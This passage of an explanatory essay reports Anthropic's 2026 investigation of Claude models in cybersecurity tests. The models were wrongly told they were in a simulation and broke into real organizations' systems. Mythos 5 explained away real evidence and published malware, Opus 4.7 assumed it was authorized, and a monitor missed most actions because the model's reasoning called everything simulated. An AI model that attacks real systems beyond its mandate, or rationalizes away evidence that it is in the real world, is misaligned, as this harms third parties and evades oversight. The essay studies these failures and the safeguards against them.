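Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, because a program's behaviour follows from code that a verifier can read in full. Ammann cites seL4, an operating-system core that withstood expert attacks on real systems that used it, including a helicopter with people on board. She expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend mostly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme is therefore also funding ways to help people find hidden assumptions, and monitors that compare incoming observations with the model.

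Proofs about software also depend on background conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The proofs about the code were still valid, but they assumed that the memory would keep what the program had stored in it.

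## Claude models told that real systems were a simulation

In 2026 Anthropic told several of its Claude language models, in writing, that they were working in a simulation with no internet access. Unlike the car designer's braking rate, which was wrong only on wet roads, this condition was false from the start. The models could reach the internet, and some of them broke into the systems of real organizations.

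This happened during cybersecurity tests called capture-the-flag exercises. A model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine on a network to retrieve hidden information, the flag. An outside company, Irregular, supplied the environments. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection, which neither company noticed, to a misunderstanding between them. The prompts also set no limits on where a model could look for the flag. The models had their usual safety training, but Anthropic ran them without its usual misuse filters to measure what they could do.

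Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic checked 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and on 30 July it reported three incidents in six runs, affecting three organizations. The two organizations it had been able to reach hadn't noticed anything. That is about one run in 23,500, but the prompt may have been false more often, because a run with an open connection and no intrusion didn't count as an incident.

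### Three responses to contrary evidence

Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, had to attack a fictional company whose name was nearly the same as a real company's. In four runs, after failing to get the flag, it found the real company online and attacked that instead. In all four, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of them, it argued that the real company must be part of the exercise.

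Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site, and 15 outside systems ran it. Early in the run, the model wrote that doing this on the real internet would be a real attack and not acceptable, but it then convinced itself that it wasn't on the real internet. It didn't recognize the certificates that secured its connections, although they were genuine, and it took the systems' 2026 date, which was correct, as proof that someone had staged the environment. When automated security scanners ran the software, the model described them as scripted actors in the exercise.

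The third model, which Anthropic uses only for internal research, lost contact with its target and looked for others. For most of the run, it treated everything it reached as simulated, including a company's system that it broke into. It later noticed that this system had no connection with the exercise, concluded that the system was real, and stopped.

The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic warned against reading much into this, because the incidents were not a controlled comparison. The models had different tasks and saw different evidence that the systems were real. For example, a company's own website is a clearer sign of this than an unfamiliar certificate.

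### Why one piece of evidence may not be enough

An agent can weigh contrary evidence correctly and still keep a false premise, if it was sure enough of the premise to begin with. The numbers here are only an illustration:

1. Prompts are usually right about the environment, so the agent starts with odds of 999 to 1 in favour of a simulation.
2. It sees something that is 20 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation.
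3. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, divides the odds by 20, which leaves about 50 to 1.

The agent should now give the real internet a probability of about 2%, up from 0.1%.

Realistic tests weaken such evidence further. Test designers often copy details of real systems so that the results will apply outside the test. Anthropic points out that a realistic-looking target is therefore not clear evidence of a real one. If the copying makes the same observation only twice as likely on the real internet as in a test, the odds fall only to about 500 to 1.

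This could excuse an agent that has seen one odd certificate, but not one that has seen hundreds of signs. Two more independent observations, each 20 times more likely on the real internet than in a simulation, would change the odds from 50 to 1 in favour of a simulation to 2.5 to 1, and then to 8 to 1 in favour of the real internet. Even if each observation were only twice as likely on the real internet, ten would be enough to reverse the odds.

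An agent can get around this arithmetic by supposing that the simulation includes a copy of the entire internet. Every observation would be as likely in the copy as in the original, so none would count against the copy. The internal research model settled on this idea for much of its run. But a copy of the whole internet is far less likely to begin with than a simulated company, so an agent that switches to this hypothesis can't keep the odds of 999 to 1.

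Even if there is only a 2% chance that the target is real, whether the agent should continue depends on the stakes. Suppose capturing the flag is worth 1 and attacking a real company does 100 units of harm. The expected harm is then 2, which is more than the flag is worth, so the agent should stop even though it is probably in a simulation.

### Replaying the transcripts

On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew part of the July account in a longer assessment. It said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models had said. Its researchers had since restarted the models from various points in the transcripts, sometimes after editing the evidence, to see what the models did next.

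Anthropic first showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs the original had received, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the outputs likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the original's reasoning had clearly treated about 1% as coming from real systems. Anthropic takes the gap as a sign of bias. But the copies hadn't read the rest of the transcript, including the false statement about the internet. An unbiased agent that started with odds of 999 to 1 in favor of a simulation would show a gap too.

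When the researchers asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real, it answered 5%. They then asked why it was going ahead given that estimate, and it lowered the figure to between 1% and 2%. The question contained no new evidence about the target, so Bayes' rule doesn't justify the change.

The researchers also replayed the transcript with edits made shortly before the model committed to the attack. When the edits added stronger signs that the system was real, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. The model stopped using its original route only when a line stated outright that the host was on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

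Opus 4.7 responded to different evidence:

| Added to the transcript | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

When the researchers asked, the model said in 89% of its answers that the company was real and in 75% that it was authorized to access the system. When they asked who had authorized it, the model conceded every time that no one had.

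The internal model's good behaviour was partly luck. The researchers replayed up to ten actions from the point where it had stopped, and it stopped again in only 5.5% of replays. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each further set of ten actions, it would have about a 50% chance of stopping within 120 actions. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

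### Keeping a false premise and ignoring its falsity

An agent may attack a real company because it still assumes the company is simulated, or it may recognize that the company is real and continue the attack. The July account suggested that Mythos 5 had still assumed its target was simulated, and that Opus 4.7 had continued after recognizing that its target was real.

The replays partly reverse this. Opus 4.7 stopped assuming that its target was simulated, but it also wrongly assumed that anything it could reach was in scope, which would have been true in a sealed simulation. Its behaviour changed when evidence contradicted this second assumption. Mythos 5 often wrote that its target might be real, but was then just as likely to act as when it hadn't.

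A list of assumptions could help an agent that keeps a false premise, if something other than the agent checks the list. For these exercises, the list might have had two entries: there is no route to the internet, and the organizers have authorized access to every reachable system. A program like the robots' assumption checkers could have tested the connection before each run and found that the first entry was false. The second would have required someone to say who gave the authorization, the question that led Opus 4.7 to concede.

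The same list would do little for an agent that already has the information that a premise is false but ignores it. The designers would need a rule for what happens when a listed assumption turns out to be false, and a way to enforce that rule from outside the agent. Anthropic has since built such a safeguard for its own tests. If a model unexpectedly gets internet access, a classifier blocks its action, ends the task and alerts a person.

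The checker should also not rely on the agent's account of its situation. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because the model's reasoning described everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

A separate incident provides better evidence that an agent can ignore the fact that a premise is false. Between 25 and 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during testing, and the model attacked a real open-source software project. AISI and Anthropic published their analyses on 23 October. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports the results of Anthropic's replays. The model started the attack in 83% of replays, but in only 13% when a warning that real people could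 be harmed was added beforehand. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real. Correcting the premise therefore helped much more before the attack began than after.

This weakness may be worse in Mythos 5 than in other models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that three other models started the attack in 0% to 13% of replays under similar conditions, though AISI also found that other models carried out unauthorized attacks in simulated tests.

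### Instructions instead of claims

Anthropic now asks its outside testers to phrase boundaries as instructions. Its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) recommends telling a model that it should not access the internet, rather than that it has no access. The instruction still applies if a configuration error gives the model internet access, which would make the claim of no access false.

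The model still has to apply the instruction, and a model that believes the internet is a replica may decide that the instruction doesn't cover it. Instructions also lose their effect as the model keeps working. In the September replays, the researchers reminded Mythos 5 to leave alone any system that its task didn't name. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, in 40% when three of its own turns came in between, and in none without a reminder.

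Rewording the claim about the internet would also have left other conditions unstated. The exercise with the similar names depended on no real company having the fictional company's name. The internal model's exercise depended on the target staying online. The target's machine was set to run for only 24 hours, but the runs in these incidents took 10 to 34 hours of active work.

Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which the target also became unreachable. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally caused this itself, much as the robot in the sealed chamber used up its oxygen. The model tried to abandon the task, but a configuration error had disabled the command for doing so. It tried to abandon the task seven more times, and between those attempts it broke into a third party's system.

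Anthropic now advises testers to confirm that each exercise is both solvable and isolated. Giving the model a working way to give up would also help. When the researchers added one to the internal model's instructions and replayed the transcript from the point where the model lost its target, it abandoned the task within four turns every time.

### Operational failure or misalignment

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had pursued their assigned task through a connection that people had left open. Axios corrected its article *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* to note that the models had not "escaped" their environment.

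By September, Anthropic had changed its view and described the behaviour as misaligned. The faults it named were recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Anthropic still thought that a sealed environment would have prevented the incidents, and it found no sign of a model pursuing its own goals. The open connection explains how the models could do harm, and the replays are about why most of them didn't stop.

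Kok Tin Gan, co-founder of the security firm NyxLab, put more weight on how people set the task. He said nobody should be surprised when an AI with a goal and a free choice of methods goes beyond the intended scope (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). His explanation fits Opus 4.7, which stopped when an operator's note forbade access, better than it fits Mythos 5.

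Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning. One of its hypotheses is that many of its training environments are simulations, so an unsure model may tend to conclude that it is in one. That conclusion was nearly always right in training, just as the short lift equation was right in a building whose power never failed. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5's training left out some exercises that rewarded models for accepting that a task was impossible, and that this was a mistake.

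Testing newer models is difficult for the same reason. Anthropic rebuilt the capture-the-flag scenario as an actual simulation, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In each of these runs, the model had correctly reasoned that at least part of the situation was fake. The lower rates are encouraging, but they don't show what the newer models would do if they mistakenly reached the same conclusion about real systems.

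Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's assessments of its own products, and language models often graded the results. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check its analysis. It has also given METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, access to transcripts and staff for an investigation planned to last at least eight weeks. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic covers the use of AI in research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that this report is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.
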